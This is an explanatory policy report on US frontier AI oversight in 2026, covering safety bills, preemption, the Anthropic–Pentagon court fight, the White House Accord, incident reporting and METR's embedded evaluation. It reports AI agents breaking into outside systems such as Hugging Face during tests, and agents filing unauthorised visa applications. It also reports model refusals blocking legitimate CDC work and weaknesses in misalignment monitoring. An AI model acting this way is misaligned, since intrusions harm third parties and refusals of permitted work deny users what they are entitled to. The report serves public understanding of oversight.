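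Eighteen months is a long time in this industry, where OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and its first GPT-6 models seven months later. A new agency needs time to write standards and recruit people who can test frontier models. It needs far less time to start receiving incident reports or to put a few evaluators in five companies, so Congress could bring those duties forward.

The AI Kill Switch Act, by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would intervene later than any of the three. It would require developers to keep the ability to shut down their systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, equal to about two and a half hours of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The sponsors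 introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face break-in, but it might not have covered that case, because it excludes incidents during structured testing and applies to systems that a company offers to others.

### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei's June essay concerned how to test a model. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued that AI progress itself had to slow down enough for safety work to keep up. The sequel, on 30 November, set out five principles for legislation. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* lists these proposals from it:

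- risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally
- independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models
- outside evaluators with employee-like access
- safety thresholds that a company must meet before it makes its models more capable
- a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help build a stronger one

The wait is the most unusual proposal. Suppose a developer needs *d* days to get from one much stronger model to the next, and must then wait *w* days before using the new one for research. If work on the successor can begin only after the wait, the number of generations a year is

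365 / (*d* + *w*)

If each generation takes 120 days to develop, a 90-day wait would cut the number of generations from about three a year to fewer than two. If AI shortened development to 30 days, the same wait would cut the number from twelve a year to three. The wait therefore slows development most when development is fastest, which is when people have the least time to notice a problem.

The real effect would be smaller, because staff and older models could keep working in the meantime. The rule would also have to define a new model, because a developer could otherwise improve one model a little every week and never trigger the wait. Enforcement would require someone inside the company who could see which models were doing the research, so the rule depends on the embedded evaluators.

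SAFE would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow, or the resources that go into development, and to keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues interpret this power as broad enough to ban fully automated AI research. These requirements would be more flexible and harder to evade than a fixed wait, but would leave much more to officials' judgment.

Amodei opposes a full pause, arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He said Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Some critics think this is far too little. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI altogether.

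The bill that Anthropic has privately shown to lawmakers is narrower than the proposals in Amodei's essays. It would let the government block a model only over a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, D.C. for the order, and no other agency could suspend a model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A judge would be a useful check after the Fable 5 shutdown. But the bill would not let the government block a model over automated research, the fourth risk in Amodei's June essay. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI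 called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than FRONTIER.

### Federal floor or federal ceiling

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can also forbid states to legislate on a subject at all. Both are forms of preemption. A federal "floor" lets states add stricter rules, while a "ceiling" does not. If Congress required an audit every two years, Illinois could keep its annual audit under a floor but not under a ceiling.

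Republicans first tried to ban state AI rules without a federal safety law to replace them. In 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues* describes how the Senate Commerce Committee then rewrote it as a condition for receiving federal broadband money. The full Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

President Trump took up the cause that December with an executive order directing the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, for instance on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. He also threatened to withhold broadband funding from states whose AI laws his administration judged harmful to American dominance, according to Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force still has to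 persuade a judge. The funding threat can work without a court victory, because a legislature may drop a bill to protect the money. A group of House Democrats introduced a bill to cancel the order, according to *Beyer, Matsui, Lieu, Jacobs, McClain Delaney Introduce Legislation*, from the Office of Rep. Don Beyer.

The Great American AI Act would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years, while leaving in place rules on their use and general laws such as consumer protection (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). In return, the country would have had a national safety law. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) judged the draft the best federal framework so far but harmful on balance because it would preempt state laws. The July version of FRONTIER would have barred states from imposing new requirements for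 risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting.

Supporters of preemption say that fifty sets of rules would burden developers and help China. That is a reasonable worry about AI law in general, but a weak argument against the existing frontier safety laws, because California, New York and Illinois have passed very similar ones and OpenAI wrote a single framework to satisfy all three. Preemption could also delay new measures to protect the public. Newsom's November proposals for independent testing and emergency shutdowns mostly concern development, so a three-year ban on state rules passed this winter could delay them until the end of 2029.

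None of the three newest bills would override stronger state laws. Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and Trahan's revised FRONTIER would displace only weaker state laws. But Anthropic's draft would override some state rules on disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. The company wrote in June that states should keep full authority to legislate "absent a strong federal law", so its position depends on whether its own bill is strong enough to justify limiting that authority.

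### Prospects after the midterms

Obernolte said on 22 November that Congress could still pass a bipartisan package before the end of the year. Democrats take over in January with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Voters gave them some reason to act, as 56% in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

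Even a large Democratic majority would not be enough to pass most bills alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate, so the Democrats would have to win over four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, or about 31 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate than the Democrats would have. Democratic committee leaders are also competing for control of AI policy, and some have lobbied against a single panel on AI.

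Trump has asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, but the newest bills would leave the strictest ones in force, so preemption is the most obvious bargaining chip. A compromise might replace the states' separate reporting forms and deadlines with one national system but let states keep stricter safety duties. SAFE has only one Republican sponsor, so it looks unlikely to become law in anything like its full form before 2029 unless the president supports it or another serious incident changes votes.

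### Objections to a regulator with the power to block

Delay is the most practical worry. While a regulator reviews a new model, a bank that wants it to defend its network has to wait along with everyone else, and a slow regulator can do nearly as much damage as a ban. Amodei himself complains that drugs take seven or eight years to get through the regulatory process. A fixed time limit like the one De Mooy proposes would prevent such delays, but it would also let an untested model through whenever the agency fell behind, so it is safe only if Congress pays for enough testers.

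Small developers fear costs that a giant can easily absorb. The thresholds address most of this concern, since FRONTIER requires a licensed verifier only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue. A company that grows past a threshold faces a harder problem. If only a few verifiers have licences and the largest developers have booked them all, the company could wait months for an appointment. FRONTIER would have the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, study the verifier market every year. This would reveal a shortage, but letting government testers take the overflow would do more to relieve it.

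Competition with China is a reason to keep any wait short. If American developers lead by only months, a 90-day wait could use up a substantial part of it. China already requires approval before a chatbot reaches the public, so a similar American rule would not put US companies at a unique disadvantage. But China's rule exempts models used only within a company, and Amodei's wait would apply to that use. Limits on chip sales could protect some of the lead. Leaders of both parties in the House support adding such limits to the annual defence bill.

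The danger of abuse by officials is harder to address. All three bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which shut down Fable 5 by letter. The Associated Press found that staff at the department's testing centre have already had to report informally to the White House. A president could punish a developer more easily through a licence than through a doubtful reading of export law, because a court would start by assuming that Congress had granted the power.

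But the president already has informal ways to stop a model, and would keep them if these bills failed. A statute can at least limit the grounds for blocking a model, require written reasons and provide an appeal. The July version of FRONTIER restricts judicial review of provisional orders, though it preserves constitutional claims. A better rule would give government evaluators early access, as SAFE does, and let a judge review an emergency order within days, as Anthropic's draft does.

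## The dispute over limits on military use of Claude

Government officials can also use their position as customers to pressure a developer. In March 2026 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, barred Anthropic's products from its systems because the company would not let it use Claude for two purposes. Two federal courts have since reached opposite results on the department's action.

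### From contract to ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms let military users analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision.

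Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms. Once Claude was running on military systems, the company could not read users' requests, alter the model or switch it off. Anthropic might never find out about a violation, and if it did, it could only complain that the Pentagon had breached the contract.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. In a memo on 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services. He also called for models "free from usage policy constraints", according to *When the court said Orwellian*.

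Amodei wanted to restrict Claude's use in autonomous warfare because he thought it was not yet reliable enough and a mistake could kill people. He wanted to restrict its use in surveillance mainly because of gaps in the law, since AI made possible kinds of monitoring that legislators had never considered.

The dispute then came to a head within nine days:

- **24 February:** Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". Otherwise he would designate it a supply chain risk, or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions.
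- **26 February:** Amodei refused publicly, writing that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" provide such access.
- **27 February:** Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.
- **3 March:** Hegseth signed two formal designations under different statutes.
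- **4 March:** Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal. Two days earlier he had written the memo that called the company an unacceptable threat to national security.

The lost contract was a small part of the threat to Anthropic. It was worth at most $200 million, or about 26 hours of the company's third-quarter revenue. Hegseth's announcement, taken literally, would have forced cloud companies and other large businesses to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

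### Two statutes and two courts

The first designation relied on 10 U.S.C. 3252, a defence procurement law from 2011. The second relied on 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on supply chain security across the federal government. According to the law firm Jones Walker, challenges under the 2018 law go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. Anthropic took its other claims to a trial court in California.

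| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
| Court and date | Northern District of California, 27 August 2026 | D.C. Circuit, 25 September 2026 |
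| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
| Outcome | Struck down | Upheld, 2 to 1 |

### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin ruled that a company does not become an adversary by openly insisting on contract terms. Section 3252 covers covert acts such as planting malicious code. Michael had warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable Claude in the middle of a military operation, but the government offered no evidence that Anthropic could do this and later dropped the claim. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might poison a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each new version and decides whether to install it, and that many other software suppliers could attempt the same.

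Hegseth had also skipped required steps. The statute required him to explain to Congress which milder measures he had considered, but his letters did not mention any. Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating with the company he was assessing.

Lin found more broadly that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government can still win by proving that it would have acted the same way without the speech.

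Much of the evidence of motive came from officials. Hegseth publicly accused Anthropic of "arrogance", and Michael, in his memo, cited its "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown. The Pentagon had accepted the two restrictions for years without calling them a security risk. Lin also found that Anthropic should have had a chance to respond before the designation. A response might have mattered because the company could easily have corrected the mistaken belief that it could control Claude remotely.

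The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic. But Lin rejected Anthropic's separate claim that Trump had exceeded his powers, and she left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with the company by lawful means.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling and the dissent

Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, read "manipulate" in section 4713 to mean arrange, operate or control, with or without a bad motive. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

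Their reasoning focused on how Anthropic shapes Claude's design by training it to decline certain tasks. If the Pentagon considers one of those tasks authorised and necessary, the training could deny the Pentagon a function it needs. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Katsas's concern that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". The government's concession about remote access does not undermine this argument, because Anthropic shapes a model before delivering it.

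The evidence that this would happen was weak. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) points out that the majority cited past refusals that Anthropic had since resolved. The refusals in Lin's account occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the commercial Claude instead of the government version. They show that training can block legitimate government work, but they are little help in predicting how the military's version would behave.

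The majority also found no retaliation. According to the National Law Review, it reasoned that the Pentagon had tolerated Anthropic's advocacy for years and acted only when the company refused a contract term. It accepted that officials needed to act quickly and so could hear Anthropic's objections afterwards, and that they could choose a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude.

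The two courts disagree about motive partly because Lin considered the whole campaign, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed only the section 4713 exclusion. A failed negotiation explains why the Pentagon would stop using Claude, and perhaps why it would keep Claude out of its contractors' military work, but not why the Federal Housing Finance Agency had to stop too or why a contractor could not use Claude for unrelated business. Still, Hegseth signed both designations on the same day over the same dispute, so it is hard to believe that a wish to punish Anthropic influenced only one of them.

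Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Courts often read a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific words before it. A rule against "stealing, forging or otherwise changing" records, for example, would not normally stop a clerk from correcting a spelling mistake. Henderson therefore limited "otherwise manipulate" to deliberately subversive acts that involve deception. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat.

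The majority has a reasonable textual argument, since Congress wrote "any person" in one law and "an adversary" in the other. But its reading covers much ordinary business. The National Law Review notes that a software company that can cut off customers for not paying could count as a risk, because it could deny the government access. Henderson's reading would still cover the more dangerous case of a supplier that hid a restriction.

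### Where the case stands

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the panel turned a law aimed at hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. Foretek (2026) reports in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* that former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request. The government opposed it on 18 November. Full-court rehearings are rare, though Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer thinks the dissent and the conflict with California improve Anthropic's chances. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in November.

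For now, both rulings apply. The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of work done under its contracts, but civilian agencies can still buy Claude, and contractors can use it for unrelated work. It is unclear whether the restriction covers shared tools, such as accounting software that handles both military and civilian business, and some companies may drop Claude altogether to be safe.

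The military has been slower to give up Claude than Hegseth's language suggested. *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (Freedom Bunker, 2026) cites a CNBC report that the military used Claude in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. In September, the Pentagon expected to move its last classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

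### Whether a supplier should have a say

Opponents of Anthropic's restrictions object that voters cannot remove a chief executive as they can a president. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* summarises its brief supporting the government, which argues that accountable officials must make decisions about war. The brief adds that a supplier that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it never intends sabotage. If a commander relies on a model for air defence, people could die because of a refusal that no elected official approved.

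The objection is strongest against case-by-case permission. Michael said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call them in real time to request an exception. An executive who decided by phone whether an operation could proceed would have a kind of veto. Amodei has described the restrictions differently, as limits on broad areas of use that leave operational decisions to the military (NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*). A fixed limit is easier to defend because officers know about it in advance and can choose another tool.

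Anthropic's side can reply that companies routinely sell to the government on agreed terms, and that Anthropic did not control the Pentagon because the Pentagon could switch to another supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch.

But the Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Anthropic, the first developer to put a frontier model on classified networks. If one developer's model were far ahead of the rest, its terms would bind any agency that needed it almost as a law would. The freedom-of-contract argument therefore depends on agencies having several good suppliers.

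Supporters of the restrictions also see them as a check on the state. If AI replaces officials who might have refused to take part in mass surveillance, a supplier's refusal can partly substitute for theirs. But this protection is fragile because company leaders can abandon it under commercial pressure. Anthropic had already given up most of its other restrictions during the negotiations.

### What the law forbids and what OpenAI accepted

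A Pentagon spokesman said in February that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal, and that the department had no interest in it or in weapons that operate without human involvement. A promise to use Claude only lawfully might therefore seem to make restrictions on these two uses unnecessary.

Existing law leaves gaps in its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Police generally need a warrant to get a person's long-term location history from a phone company, but federal agencies have bought similar data from commercial brokers without one. AI could combine such data into detailed profiles of millions of people. No treaty or federal statute bans autonomous weapons outright. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but the department can rewrite it. The executive branch also makes the first decision about what is lawful,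 often in secret. Anthropic's restrictions would therefore have ruled out some uses that "all lawful uses" permits.

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. The contract wording it published at the time allowed use for all lawful purposes, but barred the system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy required human control. Because this restriction depends partly on Pentagon policy, it weakens whenever the Pentagon relaxes that policy.

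In July OpenAI described its limits more firmly, saying its contracts allow no use for mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If these are flat prohibitions, the Pentagon accepted from OpenAI roughly what it punished Anthropic for requesting, and the Pentagon's claim that such limits endanger troops is hard to take seriously. If they only restate existing law and policy, OpenAI conceded the point that Anthropic would not. The full contracts are not public, so outsiders cannot tell which is true.

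Explaining the dispute to CNBC on 20 November, Michael said that Anthropic's terms also ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which would be a serious problem for a military supplier. His account does not match the undisputed facts in Lin's order, according to which only two restrictions remained.

A statute would be a better place for these limits than a contract. It would bind every supplier and the Pentagon itself, and elected representatives would have written it, which answers the main objection to Anthropic's terms. A contract protects the public only while it lasts, and Anthropic's restrictions stopped applying to the Pentagon's work when the Pentagon moved that work elsewhere. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI.

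### Models trained to refuse

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could apply to any leading American developer, because they all train their models to refuse some requests, such as help with making a biological weapon. If a military laboratory working on an antidote asked a model how a toxin spreads and the model refused, the developer would have designed its product not to do something the government wants done. Under the majority's reading, that could be manipulation, even if the developer had disclosed the restriction and meant well.

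To exclude a developer, an official must still find that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no milder measure is reasonably available. But the court deferred heavily to Hegseth on both points, which leaves officials free to exclude one developer and ignore another whose model refuses the same tasks. That gives them leverage in unrelated disputes, including over when a company may release a model. The Commerce Department had already used export law against Anthropic over a model's release in June.

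Developers can reduce the danger by building a separate government version, listing in the contract what it will refuse, and letting the agency test it before signing. These steps would help with accidental refusals like those at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but not with disputes like this one, in which officials understand a restriction and object to it.

A developer could also remove most of the refusals from its military models. That would lower the legal risk, but it would make the models more useful to a rogue employee or a spy with a stolen password. It would also leave the department's own rules as the main protection against an unlawful order.

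The ruling may also discourage openness. The majority relied on Anthropic's admission that it builds restrictions into Claude, so a developer that publishes less about its training gives officials less to cite against it. Yet a restriction the Pentagon does not know about is more likely to cause a failure in combat than one it has read in a contract.

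## Voluntary commitments and outside inspection

A voluntary pledge is usually weaker than a contract like Anthropic's with the Pentagon, because the company makes it to the public and no specific party can sue to enforce it. Developers have still made many such pledges. In September 2026 the US government adopted a set of them, the White House Accord, as its main response after AI agents broke into other organisations' computers that summer.

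### How a promise can bind without a penalty

A company that breaks a pledge can still lose business. A hospital choosing between two similar models may avoid the developer with a record of broken promises. A large customer can also copy a promise into its purchase contract, so that breaking it becomes an ordinary breach of contract. In both cases, the customer can respond only if it finds out about the broken promise.

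Voluntary pledges can spread when rivals copy them. In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. Other leading developers followed with their own versions, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". Within about two years, California had made such frameworks compulsory for the largest developers.

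The government can also use a company's pledge against it. In the 1990s few American websites were legally required to publish a privacy policy, but in 1998 the Federal Trade Commission accused GeoCities, a web-hosting company, of misleading users about what it did with their personal information. The company settled. A specific safety promise could support a similar case, but it would be hard to prove that a promise of "robust" controls was false.

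### How well companies kept earlier pledges

In July 2023 seven companies, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, made eight commitments to the Biden White House. They promised, among other things, to test models before release, share information about risks and protect unreleased weights. Nine more companies signed later.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments to score all 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was about 53%. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero.

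The scores measure how much an outsider could check, so the 11 companies that scored zero did not necessarily have poor security. A company with excellent security that never disclosed it would score the same as one with none, and companies have some reason to keep quiet about their defences. What outsiders can check still matters, because a pledge that works through reputation depends on outsiders checking it.

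At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more ambitious commitment, and four others joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, define the level of risk it considered intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. Twelve companies published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve on 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

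The criteria are demanding for such a young industry, but the worst gaps were in the most important part of the promise. Companies generally set no numerical limit on acceptable risk and did not specify which capabilities would make them pause. Most did keep the part that was easy for outsiders to check, which was publishing a document on their website.

### The White House Accord

The signatories on 29 September 2026 were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Microsoft and Amazon, which build their own models, did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer.

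The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the accord, which sets out four "layers of controls and audits". The first concerns a model's abilities and its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developer intends.

| Layer | What each company promised | What the accord leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models during training and deployment, and ensure that they do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | How much risk is too much |
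| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems | Whether the team can stop a training run or a release |
| External auditor or evaluator | Have an outsider assess whether the controls work | Who chooses and pays the outsider, and who sees the findings |
| Board committee | Have independent directors receive the reports and ensure that staff fix any problems | Who counts as independent |

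The accord covers training as well as release, unlike the government's pre-release reviews, so its promises would have applied to the tests in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

The accord has no penalties. Infosecurity Magazine reports that it creates no new regulatory requirements, and that Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord appoints no common auditor and prescribes no single testing method. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor, keep the findings private and still claim to have complied.

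The signatories disagreed with the White House about how much the accord had settled. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility". On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. The accord calls for internal teams that may give similar warnings, but it does not require executives to act on them before the next release.

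Officials added some deadlines on 3 December, when they met representatives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI. CNA (2026) reports these milestones from the White House statement:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls, and "aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance.

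These steps are easier to check than a promise of robust controls, because a company has either hired an auditor or it hasn't. Oddly, though, auditors could start work a month before the companies have settled the standards to audit against. The published milestones also don't require a company to release the auditor's findings.

A company that missed a deadline would face no fine, but it might fear something like the Fable 5 shutdown. That threat makes the accord more effective but less voluntary. Because the accord does not define a breach, officials could also punish one company for a lapse they overlook in another.

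### The SI Force and incident reporting

On 4 October Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its recommendations are due within 120 days, by 1 February 2027, the day after the accord's second deadline.

MeriTalk (2026) reports that Clayton wants a timely and comprehensive process for reporting incidents. Developers had already disclosed several cases in which agents entered outside systems during tests, and The New York Times had reported that Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's website between May and August. Clayton said officials immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. He rejected the idea that an agent's autonomy excuses its maker, saying, "If your product does that, you are responsible."

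In mid-October the SI Force was still considering whether to make reporting mandatory. Its role is to advise the president, so a general duty to report, with penalties, would probably need an act of Congress. Until then, federal officials depend on companies' cooperation, the press, and reports filed under state laws.

Any new rule would need a wider trigger than California's, which did not cover the Hugging Face break-in, and a duty to search for incidents. Anthropic's search for cases of unauthorised access missed a set of test transcripts, which staff noticed in August while assembling transcripts for METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Californian nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned about 481 million transcripts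 and found no other cases as serious. Because nobody at the company discovered the January incident until August, a 72-hour reporting deadline that starts on discovery would not have helped in the months between.

### Evaluators inside the company

Preparing for an outside review therefore turned up something that a company's own check had missed. In his September essay, Amodei proposed making such reviews permanent. Every frontier developer would admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with ongoing access like an employee's, who would check whether the company does what it claims to do. According to The Indian Express, they would have desks, badges and laptops, and would examine how the company trains its models as well as the finished products.

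Anthropic announced the first such arrangement on 15 October. Six employees of METR, an outside evaluator, received office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories. METR can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing what it covers. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking significant control over what outside reviewers could publish.

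Most of Anthropic's other evaluators will have less freedom. The company plans three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate narrow questions and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's work on biological and chemical weapons, is in that tier.

An auditor hired by the company usually agrees on a scope with it, checks records against a written standard and leaves. The annual audits that Illinois will require fit this pattern. An embedded evaluator, by contrast, can choose new questions as work goes on, and can talk to an engineer the day after an alarm instead of reading about it the following year.

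An evaluator's independence also depends on its funding. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no compensation from developers, though they give it access to their models and free use of them, which it also uses for research. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic's criteria rule out evaluators who own shares in the company or depend on it financially. But the company still chooses its evaluator, and losing access to unreleased models would hurt even a research group that takes no money.

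Six people also can't monitor a company of this size unaided. If each read one transcript a minute for 2,000 hours a year, the team would need nearly 670 years to read the 481 million that Anthropic scanned. The team will have to rely on samples and software, some of it Anthropic's own.

Other developers have accepted some inspection. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a pilot assessment in February and March. OpenAI has also promised to embed evaluators, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

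### What METR concluded about Anthropic

Anthropic's framework commits it to publishing regular reports on the risks from its models. The August 2026 report raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed that filters meant to stop models from helping with biological weapons had been off for 133 million chats with contractors over eleven months, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026).

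METR published a review of the misalignment chapter on 20 October. Its staff did this work before the embedding agreement and with much less access. They relied only on the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to redact or block the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called the company's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. An argument based on limited capability stops holding as models improve. The reviewers were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk, and examples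 missing from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

METR had far more access for a second project, which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Over about eleven weeks, it studied internal data and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, probably in large part because of AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

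Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). That is a serious reason, but the redactions mean the public has to trust METR on one of the most important questions about the company. A regulator bound by confidentiality could read the full version without revealing it to competitors.

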